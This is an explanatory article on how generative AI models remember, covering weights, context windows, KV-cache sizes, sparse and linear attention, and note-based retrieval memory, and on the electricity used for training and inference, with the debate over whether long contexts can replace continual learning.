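# Long-term memory and power consumption as limits on generative AI, and how soon they might be overcome

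## How a generative model remembers and where its electricity goes

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or code after training on very large collections of examples. The best known are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It writes an answer one token at a time, each time calculating which token is likely to come next.

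A generative model retains almost nothing from the text it processes after training, so a user who explains a project in the morning must explain it again in the evening unless software around the model has saved notes. The data centres that run these models also need power faster than many grids can supply it. Taking more past text into account uses more electricity, because the model has to store and move more data for every word it writes.

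### Weights and context

A language model holds information in two places. One is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. During training, a program gives the model a passage, compares the predicted next token with the real one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold grammar, facts and many habits of reasoning and style, though nobody can point to a single number that holds a given fact. Most of the weights are in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, cite earlier research which found that these layers are important for recalling factual associations.

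The other place is the context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents that the user or the software has added, and the part of the answer already written. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives a window of 128K tokens for Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. Meta reports nearly four characters per token for English, so the window holds about half a million characters, the length of a longish novel.

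Models make good use of information in their context, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Given the documentation for an unfamiliar programming interface, a model can combine it with what it already knows about programming and write correct calls. But the weights do not change, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and the model can lose the new ability once the documentation leaves the context.

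When somebody uses a model, the computer runs only the forward half of the training procedure. It reads the weights, does the multiplications and puts out a token. It calculates no error, because nobody has supplied the right answer, and it doesn't change the weights. After generation the program discards the model's internal state, and *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) observes that a standard model has no mechanism for carrying information from one session to the next. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) says that models in use "learn essentially nothing", and that human experts do the learning for them by assembling new data and building a new model.

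A provider could in principle run the training step on live conversations, but there are practical problems. One copy of the weights usually serves many people, so an update from one person's chat would change the model for everyone else. The extra step also takes computation, and a network that trains on new material can lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. So when a chatbot mentions a detail from a user's chat last month, it is usually because its software saved a note and put it back into the context.

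### How attention reads earlier tokens

Nearly all current language models use some form of the transformer, a design in which a mechanism called attention lets each token use information from the tokens before it. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer attention works as follows.

The model multiplies its current representation of a token by three sets of weights and obtains three lists of numbers, the query, the key and the value. The key serves to match the token with later ones, and the value carries the content that later tokens can take from it. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score for each. It then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Finally it adds up the values, each in proportion to its share. In symbols, for a new token with query q, with all keys so far in a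 table K and all values in a table V:

output = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the length of a query or key, the division keeps the scores in a workable range, and softmax turns the scores into shares. In the sentence "Maria lent Tom her bicycle because he", the token "he" might give a large share to "Tom", which adds information about Tom to the model's representation of "he". Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, which can capture different relations between tokens.

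The amount of computation depends on the number of comparisons. The model compares the first token of a prompt only with itself, the second with itself and the first, and the thousandth with itself and the 999 before it. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore requires about 500,000 comparisons per head, and a prompt ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many, or 50 million.

That is the attention part only. The rest of the work, mainly in the feed-forward layers, grows in simple proportion to length. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, count both parts and arrive at this number of operations per layer for a prompt of n tokens:

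4·n·w²·(5 + R) + 4·n²·w

Here w is the width of the model, or how many numbers represent one token, and R is the ratio of key-value heads to query heads, which the section on the cache below explains. The two terms are equal when n = w·(5 + R). For Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, that is roughly 42,000 tokens. Below that length, doubling the prompt falls well short of quadrupling the work. The squared term matters for whole books and large bodies of code. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues left it out of their final formula because it mattered so little in the energy measurements they used, where prompts had at most 4,096 tokens.

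### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A token's keys and values do not depend on later tokens, so serving software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them for each new token. This cache divides the work of answering into two phases.

In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in parallel and fills the cache. The chip fetches a portion of the weights from its memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. In the second phase, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip has to read the whole cache and all the weights that the model uses for that token.

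Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that an H100, the Nvidia chip used in much of the published research, can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. Decode for a single user performs only about one operation per byte fetched, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time, waiting for data. This happens even though the chip already uses high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers and placed beside the processor to supply data quickly.

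Providers reduce the waste by serving many users in the same pass (batching), so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. Each conversation generally has its own cache, though, which must be read separately. Singh calculates that for Llama 3 70B with one user, reading the cache takes more traffic than reading the weights only beyond 427,000 tokens of context. With 32 users at once, the threshold falls to about 13,400 tokens each. These figures come from chip and model specifications, not measurements, so real systems will deviate, but there is little doubt that batching helps less as contexts grow longer.

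### The size of the key-value cache

The size of the cache in bytes follows from the layout of the model:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the family, lists 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 64 attention heads and a width of 8,192 for the 70B model. Dividing the width by the number of attention heads gives a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, one token (a word or less of text) takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A context of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes.

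The weights of the same model occupy 140 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. For a single conversation of 128K tokens, taken as 131,072, the cache comes to 42.9 gigabytes, about 31 per cent of the size of the weights, according to *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026). One hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens each would need close to a terabyte, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management.

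The arithmetic uses Llama 3 70B, now an old model, because Meta published its layout. Later designs store much less. Even Llama 3 saves memory by having 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that the same cache would take 336 gigabytes without this sharing. DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 Chinese model among Singh's examples, stores compressed keys and values. *Minima-KV* (2026) reports that only 16 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers keep a growing cache, while the others keep a state of fixed size and update it as they process the text. Kimi Linear combines compression with fixed-size states, according to the layout in *KV-LTM* (2026).

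| Model | Bytes per token | Cache at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B if heads shared nothing | 2,621,440 | 336 GB |
| Llama 3 70B as built | 327,680 | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 | 8.8 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 | 8.4 GB |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 8,064 | 1.0 GB |

The models differ in size and ability, so the table does not isolate the effect of the design, and the last two rows omit the fixed states. Still, Kimi Linear's cache is one-fortieth the size of Llama 3 70B's, so no single figure should be taken as typical of language models in general. In all the designs in the table, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

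### Power, energy and the cost of a token

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A watt is one joule a second, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour. Large installations are usually measured in gigawatts (billions of watts) and terawatt-hours (trillions of watt-hours). A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. The distinction matters because a grid has to deliver the power at every moment, including the coldest evening of the year, while the fuel burned and most of the bill depend on the energy.

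Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 H100 chips, each with a rated limit of 700 watts. Together, the chips could draw about 11.5 megawatts. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and each chip performed about 400 trillion per second, so an uninterrupted run on all the chips would have taken about 67 days. At that power, it would have used about 18.5 gigawatt-hours. This estimate is rough because the chips may not have run at their limit throughout, and it leaves out the electricity used by the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling.

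Inference, the running of a finished model to produce output, uses far less energy each time than training, but it continues for as long as the model is in service. Its energy use is commonly measured in joules per token. As an illustration with round numbers, a server that draws 10 kilowatts, or 10,000 joules a second, and generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its users takes 1 joule per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens then takes 1,000 joules, or about 0.28 watt-hours. At that rate, a service that gave a billion such answers a day would use as much energy in 66 days as the training run above. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite an estimate that inference takes up to 90 per cent of the energy a model uses over its life, though the share for any one model depends on how many people use it and for how long.

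Some of the electricity that enters a data centre never reaches a computer. Pumps, fans and chillers use some of it to remove heat, and transformers and backup batteries lose a little. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity the whole site uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. At an illustrative PUE of 1.2, the answer above would use 0.33 watt-hours instead of 0.28. The full calculation for an answer's electricity use is then server power × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens per second × PUE.

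A large part of the energy used inside the chip goes into moving data. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that an arithmetic operation uses about 1.9 trillionths of a joule and a memory operation about 4.3 trillionths. The predictions of their simple model differed from the measured energy per token by 39 per cent on average, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Reading a prompt draws more power than writing the answer, but writing uses most of the energy in a long answer because it takes longer. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on a single H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory. With four prompts of 2,048 tokens each, the chip was busy 98 per cent of the time and drew about 559 watts when each answer was one token long. When each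 answer was 128 tokens long, it was busy 57 per cent of the time and drew about 273 watts. With sixteen prompts at once, the total energy used rose from 1,028 joules for one-token answers to 11,455 joules for 512-token answers.

The energy a model uses per token therefore depends on how it is run, and a figure for it means little without those conditions. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 512 tokens in and 512 out, the formula of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues gives about 0.07 joules a token on an H100 that handles up to a thousand requests together. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured 4.9 joules a token for the same lengths when a single request ran alone on an H200. Batching does not explain the whole gap, because the chip and the serving software also differed.

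### What it would mean to overcome each limit

People who agree about the technology can still give different dates for when these limits will be overcome, because they define "overcome" differently.

The least demanding definition of memory is capacity, meaning that the context can hold everything a task requires, even if it all vanishes when the task is over. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) reject this definition in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of the field. They say a system with memory has to decide what to store, revise it when the facts change, and delete it when necessary. They ask whether the stored material outlasts the current conversation and whether it improves what the system does later. A well-kept file of notes could pass that test without any change to the model's weights.

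Zhang and colleagues set a stricter goal, that the model's weights must store what it learned from the context, and they measure this with two rates. The consolidation rate is the share of the improvement from the context that remains once the context is removed. The retention rate is the model's score after the update on everything that should have stayed the same, divided by its score before. Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of questions about an unfamiliar program correctly, 80 per cent with the manual in its context, and 65 per cent without the manual after an update to its weights. It has kept 45 of the 60 points gained, a consolidation rate of 75 per cent. If its score on unrelated tests fell from 90 to 81, the retention rate is 90 per cent. Both rates have to stay high after every update because losses compound, and a model that lost a tenth of its score at each daily update would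 have less than half of it left after a week.

Dupoux and colleagues go further and want a system that learns as a child does, choosing for itself what to attend to and when to try something out, without engineers preparing the data. By that standard, a company that retrained its model every night on the day's conversations would not have overcome the limit, however well the model remembered them.

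When engineers talk about reducing a model's electricity use, they may mean using fewer joules per token, which is the easiest figure to measure but also the easiest to misread. When Vellaisamy and colleagues lengthened a small model's answers from 10 tokens to 512, the energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72 because the fixed energy used to read the prompt was spread over more output. The total energy rose fivefold. A whole industry's electricity use can also rise if cheaper tokens lead people to use many more of them, which economists call a rebound effect.

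An AI company may be satisfied with its electricity supply once chips or money limit it first, even if the grid is still under strain. The grid operator has to determine whether there are enough generating capacity and power lines to meet demand from data centres and everyone else. Annual totals are not enough to determine this, because a country can have terawatt-hours to spare over the year and still lack a gigawatt where and when a company wants to switch on a data centre.

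## The case that longer contexts will serve as memory

A new employee learns a job by doing it for months. If a language model could hold a record of months of work in its context and learn from it, its unchanging weights would matter little. Solving the memory problem would then mean making contexts long enough and cheap enough to run.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the most prominent advocate of this view. On the Big Technology Podcast (July 2025), he pointed out that models already learn within the context window. He saw "no reason" why a context could not reach 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, once companies had the means to run it. He said this would fill many, but not all, of the gaps left by the lack of continual learning.

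Amodei argued the point at greater length in February 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI will have much less effect than people expect until it can learn on the job. Patel gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei replied that an engineer may need six months to get to know a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. In his view, lengthening the context further "isn't a research problem". A company has to train the model on longer texts and then find enough memory for the key-value cache.

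Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code already records most of what a programmer needs to know. Amodei took this as support, since it meant the context had supplied everything a person would have had to learn. But the argument only works where somebody has written the knowledge down or a model can find it out. For the video editor, Amodei suggested that a model could read the history of past edits, look up what viewers wrote about earlier interviews and question the staff. That is plausible for some jobs, but how much of an editor's judgement a model could recover this way would have to be measured, and neither man offered a measurement.

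Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" and expects that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. It also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who makes the weaker claim that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. This could be true even if long contexts turned out to work poorly as memory.

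Context also has a technical advantage over weights. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, says that a model sometimes confuses what it learned in training and gives the wrong date for an event, while information in its context is "really sharp and clear". Search Engine Roundtable's *Jeff Dean* reports that he attributes this to attention, which gives the model access to the exact text.

### How much context a job would need

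*The huge potential implications of long context inference*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates how long a model could record its work before filling its context. If the model takes two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, a million tokens last about half an hour, 10 million last about six hours, and 10 billion last eight months of continuous recording.

Text is far more compact. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds another 60,000. Rounding the total up to 100,000 tokens a day gives about 36 million a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of several hundred for the same period, so the context length needed depends heavily on whether words alone can represent the work. They probably can for a lawyer's correspondence, but much of the relevant experience of someone who edits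 video or designs buildings is visual.

With Llama 3 70B's cache of 327,680 bytes per token, even the text version of a year would take 11.8 terabytes for one user, the entire memory of nearly 150 H100 chips. Designers have therefore tried to reduce each part of the cache formula. They can store fewer bytes in each entry, keep fewer entries than there are tokens, or have fewer layers keep a cache that grows with the context. The Chinese developer DeepSeek points out in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that these savings multiply.

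### Smaller entries

In grouped-query attention, heads share keys and values, which cuts Llama 3 70B's cache to an eighth. This makes the heads somewhat less flexible, because those that share a set can use different queries but must apply them to the same keys and values for each earlier token.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2, stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, shared by all the heads. Fixed sets of weights turn this list into separate keys and values for each head, so the heads can still differ. The model learns during training what to put in the list. Later tokens cannot use details that don't fit, and it is hard to predict which details those will be.

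Designers can also store each cached number in fewer bits. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026 with open weights, uses about four bits for most of its cached numbers, where Llama 3 normally uses 16. DeepSeek trained the model with this rounding so that it could adapt, and reports only marginal losses. The company kept eight bits for the part of the cache covering the most recent tokens, because rounding that part more coarsely reduced accuracy.

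### Reading only selected tokens

Smaller entries leave the number of comparisons unchanged. Sparse attention reduces it by letting each new token read only a selection of the earlier ones. The version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the preceding generation, combines selection with compression along the text:

1. The model merges the cache entries of every few neighbouring tokens into one. The merged entry is a weighted average, and the model calculates the weights from the tokens themselves.
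2. A small component called an indexer compares the new token with all merged entries, using much shorter queries and keys than the main attention does, and gives each entry a rough score.
3. The main attention reads only the entries with the highest scores, together with the most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

Other layers in DeepSeek-V4 merge many more tokens into each entry and read every entry. DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, the larger of the two V4 models needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. The cache is about 2 per cent of the size it would be with a common form of grouped-query attention at 16 bits.

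Selection and merging carry different risks. If the indexer gives an important clause a low score, the main attention skips it for that token, but the entry stays in the cache and a later token may still attend to it. Because selection keeps every entry, on its own it saves computation but not storage. Merging saves storage by averaging entries, but detail lost in the average can't be recovered. That detail could be a clause of two or three tokens that reverses the meaning of a contract.

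DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing work between layers. Some layers calculate their own merged entries, some reuse an earlier layer's entries but make their own selection from them, and others reuse both the entries and the selection. In the second half of the network, one layer's indexer scores the whole context and picks 2,048 blocks of 8 positions. Later indexers search only those 16,384 positions, and each attention layer reads 512 entries. DeepSeek did not make all layers share a single selection because it had noted that this limits performance in earlier designs.

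For almost all the tokens in a prompt, the model also skips most of the computation in the second half of the network, because it derives the long-range cache for those layers from the output of the first half. This nearly halves the computation needed to read a prompt. It is useful for agents, programs in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task, because they read far more than they write.

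### Layers with a fixed memory

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. An ordinary layer keeps the key and value of every token, whereas a linear layer multiplies each key by its value and adds the result to a table of fixed size. *HYPIC* (2026), a paper on reusing caches in such models, gives the basic form, which in simplified notation is:

S(new) = S(old) + φ(k)·vᵀ

output = φ(q)ᵀ·S / φ(q)ᵀ·z

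Here S is the table, k and v are the new token's key and value, q is its query, φ is a simple transformation of keys and queries, and z is the running sum of the transformed keys, which normalizes the output. The computation now grows in proportion to the length of the text, because the model updates and reads the table once for each token, however many came before.

Suppose keys and values have 128 numbers each and φ leaves their length unchanged. The table then has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. From the 65th token on, the linear layer takes less space than a cache would. But the table can keep at most 128 keys completely separate. After that, new entries overlap with old ones, and a query for one fact also returns traces of others. Newer versions let old content fade, or remove the old value for a key before writing a new one, which uses the same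 space better. State-space layers, a related family, also carry a state of fixed size from token to token.

Most designs therefore keep some ordinary layers. Solar Open 2, a model from July 2026, has 36 linear layers and 12 ordinary ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the ordinary layers are there for their "exact global recall", which linear attention lacks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 30 linear layers and 10 ordinary ones. With a context of 128K tokens, each of its ordinary layers takes 256 times as much memory as a linear one, so the ordinary layers account for about 99 per cent of the total, which is still only about a quarter of what 40 ordinary layers would need. Better linear layers would save little more memory. A large further reduction would require removing more ordinary layers, and the model would lose some exact recall.

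In a simpler hybrid, most layers use a sliding window, attending only to the most recent tokens. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares three designs with nearly the same number of weights, which isolates the effect of the design better than comparing finished products does. At 256K tokens, the version with 32 ordinary layers needs 32 gibibytes of cache (about 34 gigabytes). A hybrid with 7 ordinary and 21 linear layers needs 7 gibibytes, and one with 5 ordinary layers and 27 that keep only the last 128 tokens needs 5 gibibytes. In both hybrids, nearly all the memory goes to the ordinary layers, which attend to the whole context, so the sliding-window version needs less because it has fewer of them.

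### What the savings add up to

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network, about eight times as many as Llama 3 70B. Its long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.11 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. The Llama model needs 42 gigabytes for the same number of tokens, 368 times as much. The 0.11 gigabytes excludes the cache for recent tokens, which does not grow with the text.

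The next table shows only the storage each design would need for the amounts of experience discussed above, assuming four tokens for every three of Amodei's 100 million words. Neither model can accept more than a small part of the longer entries, since Llama 3 is limited to 128K tokens and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to a million.

| Content of the context | Tokens | Cache in the Llama 3 70B design | Cache in the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash design |
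|---|---|---|---|
| One full window of a 2026 model | 1 million | 328 GB | 0.9 GB |
| A year of reading and thinking, as text | 36 million | 11.8 TB | 32 GB |
| 100 million words | 133 million | 43.7 TB | 119 GB |
| Eight months of screenshots | 10 billion | 3,277 TB | 8.9 TB |

The engineering argument has held up well on storage. One H100 with nothing else on it could easily hold a year of text, and two could hold every word a person hears in a lifetime. A full record of the screen is still out of reach for an ordinary user.

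Computation is a harder constraint. DeepSeek calculates that the work of writing one token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. But some indexers still go through the whole text, and if the increase is proportional to length, the work per token at 133 million tokens would be about 34 times the short-context figure. The work of reading the text in the first place would grow faster, because a context 100 times as long still requires 10,000 times as many indexer comparisons, even if each takes little computation.

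In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* (February 2026), Dean calls today's contexts "way too short", but he does not expect the quadratic methods now in use to reach a billion tokens, let alone a trillion. He wants systems that give the "illusion" of attending to trillions of tokens by narrowing them down in stages to the few documents that matter. DeepSeek's staged indexers already do something similar inside the model. Dean's position differs from Amodei's, though less so if new attention designs count as engineering.

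### Advertised lengths since 2020

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had a context window of just over 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, according to *You Exist In The Long Context*. By late 2023, GPT-4 Turbo had reached 128K, a 64-fold increase in about three years. *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) described Google's Gemini 1.5 as having the longest window of any large foundation model up to then, and Gemini 1.5 Pro eventually accepted 2 million tokens. Google DeepMind also had a version that could take 10 million, but did not release it because of the cost, according to Epoch AI.

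After that, most leading companies' context windows grew little. Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's window to a million tokens in 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison described as catching up with Google and OpenAI. At the start of 2026, Transformer still put the longest windows at around 1 to 2 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash offers a million. Epoch AI had estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year and argued that even a fraction of that pace would soon have large consequences. At 30-fold a year, the 2 million tokens of 2024 would have grown to 1.8 billion by 2026.

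The price of using the window has fallen. In March 2026, Anthropic began charging its standard rate for the full million-token windows of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At the time, Google charged more per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000. Anthropic's flat price suggests that long prompts had become cheaper for it to serve, though companies also set prices to win customers. This history fits Amodei's claim that serving is the obstacle reasonably well, but the claim doesn't explain why cheaper serving has so far led to lower prices and not to windows of 10 or 100 million tokens. Perhaps customers have little use for a longer window until models make better use of the current one.

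### How much of the window a model can use

The advertised context length is the number of tokens the software accepts, but the model may still fail to find and combine what it needs among them. Patel told Amodei that people notice a decline in quality when contexts get very long. Amodei attributed this to companies training a model on short texts and then serving it with long ones, and acknowledged that training on long texts may be harder.

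Developers do train on short texts first. ZGCM-1 was trained on texts of 16K tokens, then 64K and then 256K, and DeepSeek trained the sparse attention of V4.1-Flash from scratch at 64K. Training on long texts is expensive, and examples of months of connected work are rarer than web pages. Money and data can fix the decline if Amodei's diagnosis is right, but they can't fix losses that come from the attention design itself, such as detail blurred by merging.

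Early on, developers usually tested long contexts by hiding one fact, such as a product number, in a long text and asking the model for it. In the Latent Space interview, Dean called this test saturated, at least up to about 128K tokens, meaning that models now score too well on it for developers to learn anything from the result. He wants tests with several hidden facts, or realistic tests that require the model to produce an answer from the whole text. Looking up a product number requires one successful match between a query and a key, but to learn an audience's taste from 200 past edits, a model has to compare them all and notice what they have in common, including cuts that nobody explained. Success at the lookup is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the kind of learning Patel asked about.

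Vending Bench is closer to a real job, since a model has to run a vending machine business at a profit over a long series of decisions. Epoch AI reports that models sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before their context windows are full. It also describes a problem familiar to many users, that a model in a long conversation gives too much weight to its own earlier mistakes until the user opens a new one. A longer window makes this worse because the mistakes stay in it. These observations date from the period of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models have improved a great deal since then, so they illustrate a type of failure but don't measure how common it is now. Epoch AI thought that models were getting much better at using their contexts, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over a whole task, would keep them coherent for longer.

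For 2026 models, developers' own claims are more favourable. DeepSeek reports that its strongest V4 model surpasses Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens. But a model can outrank a competitor and still lose much of its accuracy between 100,000 tokens and a million, so this result doesn't establish how much of the context is usable. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate the energy use of language models, reports that outsiders had not yet replicated DeepSeek-V4's efficiency figures. It sensibly proposes counting such savings only if quality holds up at the stated length on a long-context benchmark such as RULER. By that rule, the 368-fold reduction calculated above is established as a saving in bytes, but it counts only provisionally as a more efficient form of memory.

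### A finite record

The most basic objection is that any context window eventually fills up. In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), Charles O'Neill and Harry Partridge of Baseten, which sells services for running models, describe today's models as amnesiacs that start again from a summary once the window is full. They add that the cache soon takes more memory than all the weights, and conclude that lasting knowledge has to move into the weights.

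The point about size was fair for older designs. Llama 3 70B's cache outgrows its weights at about 427,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache would not do so until around 310 million tokens, even if each weight in the main network took only half a byte. The cache still grows without limit, but slowly enough that size alone no longer rules out using long contexts as memory.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises a different objection, that everything a model learns in its context vanishes when the conversation ends. This is partly the provider's choice. Serving systems can already keep caches on disk, and DeepSeek does so to avoid processing the same opening text twice. A user could in principle resume a saved context after a month. But the saved cache works only with the model that produced it, because a new model has different weights, which produce different keys and values.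 With every new release, the provider would have to reprocess the whole history, which takes more computation and electricity the longer the history is.

A saved context is also hard to correct. Each entry in the cache depends on the text before it, so removing a wrong statement from the first week means recalculating nearly every entry after it. The alternative is to add a correction at the end and rely on the model to use it instead of the original. Han and colleagues include updating and deletion in their definition of memory, and a long context does both badly.

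Defenders of the view reply that a model doesn't need to keep everything, because it can replace old text with a summary, a step known as compaction. Attention that takes less compute allows that summary to be very long. Epoch AI concedes that summaries easily lose tacit knowledge, which people have trouble putting into words, but answers that a context window many times larger needs far less compression, and that a model could use idle time to reorganise its record and connect new information with old. It also suggests storing experience as a trained key-value cache, which could hold more than a written summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues with fair confidence that context and stored memories together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. This claim is weaker than Amodei's about 100 million words, and easier to defend, because much of the record can stay outside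 the context until the model needs it.

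## The case that stored notes and retrieval will serve as memory

A model that keeps notes doesn't have to hold its whole history in its context. When it finishes a task, it can write a few short notes to be loaded at the start of every later conversation, and save fuller documentation in files that it opens only when it needs them. Supporters think external memory can largely replace changes to the weights once models get better at writing and using notes, an improvement that requires no new learning method.

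Unlike a saved context, notes are ordinary text, so a new model can read notes written by an older one, and a user can correct one line without recalculating everything after it. Notes also take much less space. The 36 million tokens used in the previous section to represent a year of reading and thinking take up about 144 megabytes as text, compared with 32 gigabytes as a cache in the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash design.

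The short notes use up context because they go into every conversation. Suppose a model with a window of a million tokens reserves half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. Supporters answer that most permanent notes can just point to a file. If that cuts the notes to 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days, and by then a newer model could probably rewrite them more concisely.

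Writing good notes is difficult because the model has to separate new information from the task from what every copy already has from training, then predict how a copy without the context will interpret a short sentence. Supporters also concede that notes only supply information about a particular user or company. The model's general ability would still improve only when its developer released a new version.

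### One fact from conversation to deletion

Suppose a user writes on Monday 2 March 2026, "My sister is coming to stay on Friday, and she can't eat nuts." *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would handle the message as follows.

The system first waits for a suitable moment to extract facts. Many memory systems call a language model after every exchange, which uses a lot of tokens. This one collects exchanges into a segment and closes it when the subject changes. It turns each exchange into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculates:

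surprise = 1 − max(similarity to the segment's average, similarity to the latest exchange)

Li and colleagues' system calculates the surprise of a new exchange by subtracting its highest similarity to earlier exchanges from 1. If two earlier exchanges were about dinner, a further remark about dinner might have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to them, which gives a surprise of 0.2. A question about tax, with similarities of 0.2 and 0.3, gives 0.7. The system also considers the length of the current segment of conversation and how much the new exchange would weaken the segment's coherence. Li and colleagues report that, on one test, their system used 86 per cent fewer tokens to build its memory than A-Mem, an earlier system.

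A language model then reads the closed segment once and writes records that make sense on their own. For example, it replaces "she" with "the user's sister" and "on Friday" with "on 6 March 2026". Each record includes its type, the people and topics involved, the period it applies to and a link to the original messages. The system stores the records and indexes them by meaning, person, topic and date.

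In April, the user asks for a menu for a family dinner and doesn't mention nuts. A planning step breaks the request into several searches, perhaps for who is coming and what they can't eat. The software runs these searches over the indexes and the original messages, merges the results and puts the best ones into the context. The answer can take the allergy into account only if the planning step includes a search for it.

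Later the user adds, "It's only peanuts." Li and colleagues' store only ever adds records, so the old one remains and the system has to prioritize the newer one. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each new item with up to 20 related ones, and a model then adds it, revises an existing entry or skips it. Revising keeps outdated facts out of later searches, but a mistaken revision can destroy a correct entry.

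Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. To remove a fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other source that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

### Files, vectors, graphs and summaries

In the simplest design, the model keeps plain text files. It searches them for words, opens the promising ones and edits them as a programmer edits code. Users can read the files too. The drawback is that searching can be slow, since each search may take many rounds of model output.

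Vector search is much faster. The system converts the question into an embedding and fetches the stored passages closest to it. When a model then answers from those passages, the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). But "she can't eat nuts" and "it's only peanuts" are close in meaning, and their similarity doesn't show which is current. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemOps* that such searches can overlook a statement's age and validity.

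A graph stores people, things and events as points and the relations between them as links, which can carry dates. To find out what Friday's guests can't eat, the system follows one link from the visit to the sister and another from her to the allergy. Graphs suit questions that combine several facts or depend on time. However, they take more work to maintain, and an error in extracting a fact creates a wrong link.

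Compaction needs no search, because the model continues from its own summary. Anything the summary omits is lost unless the software keeps the original, so many systems keep both.

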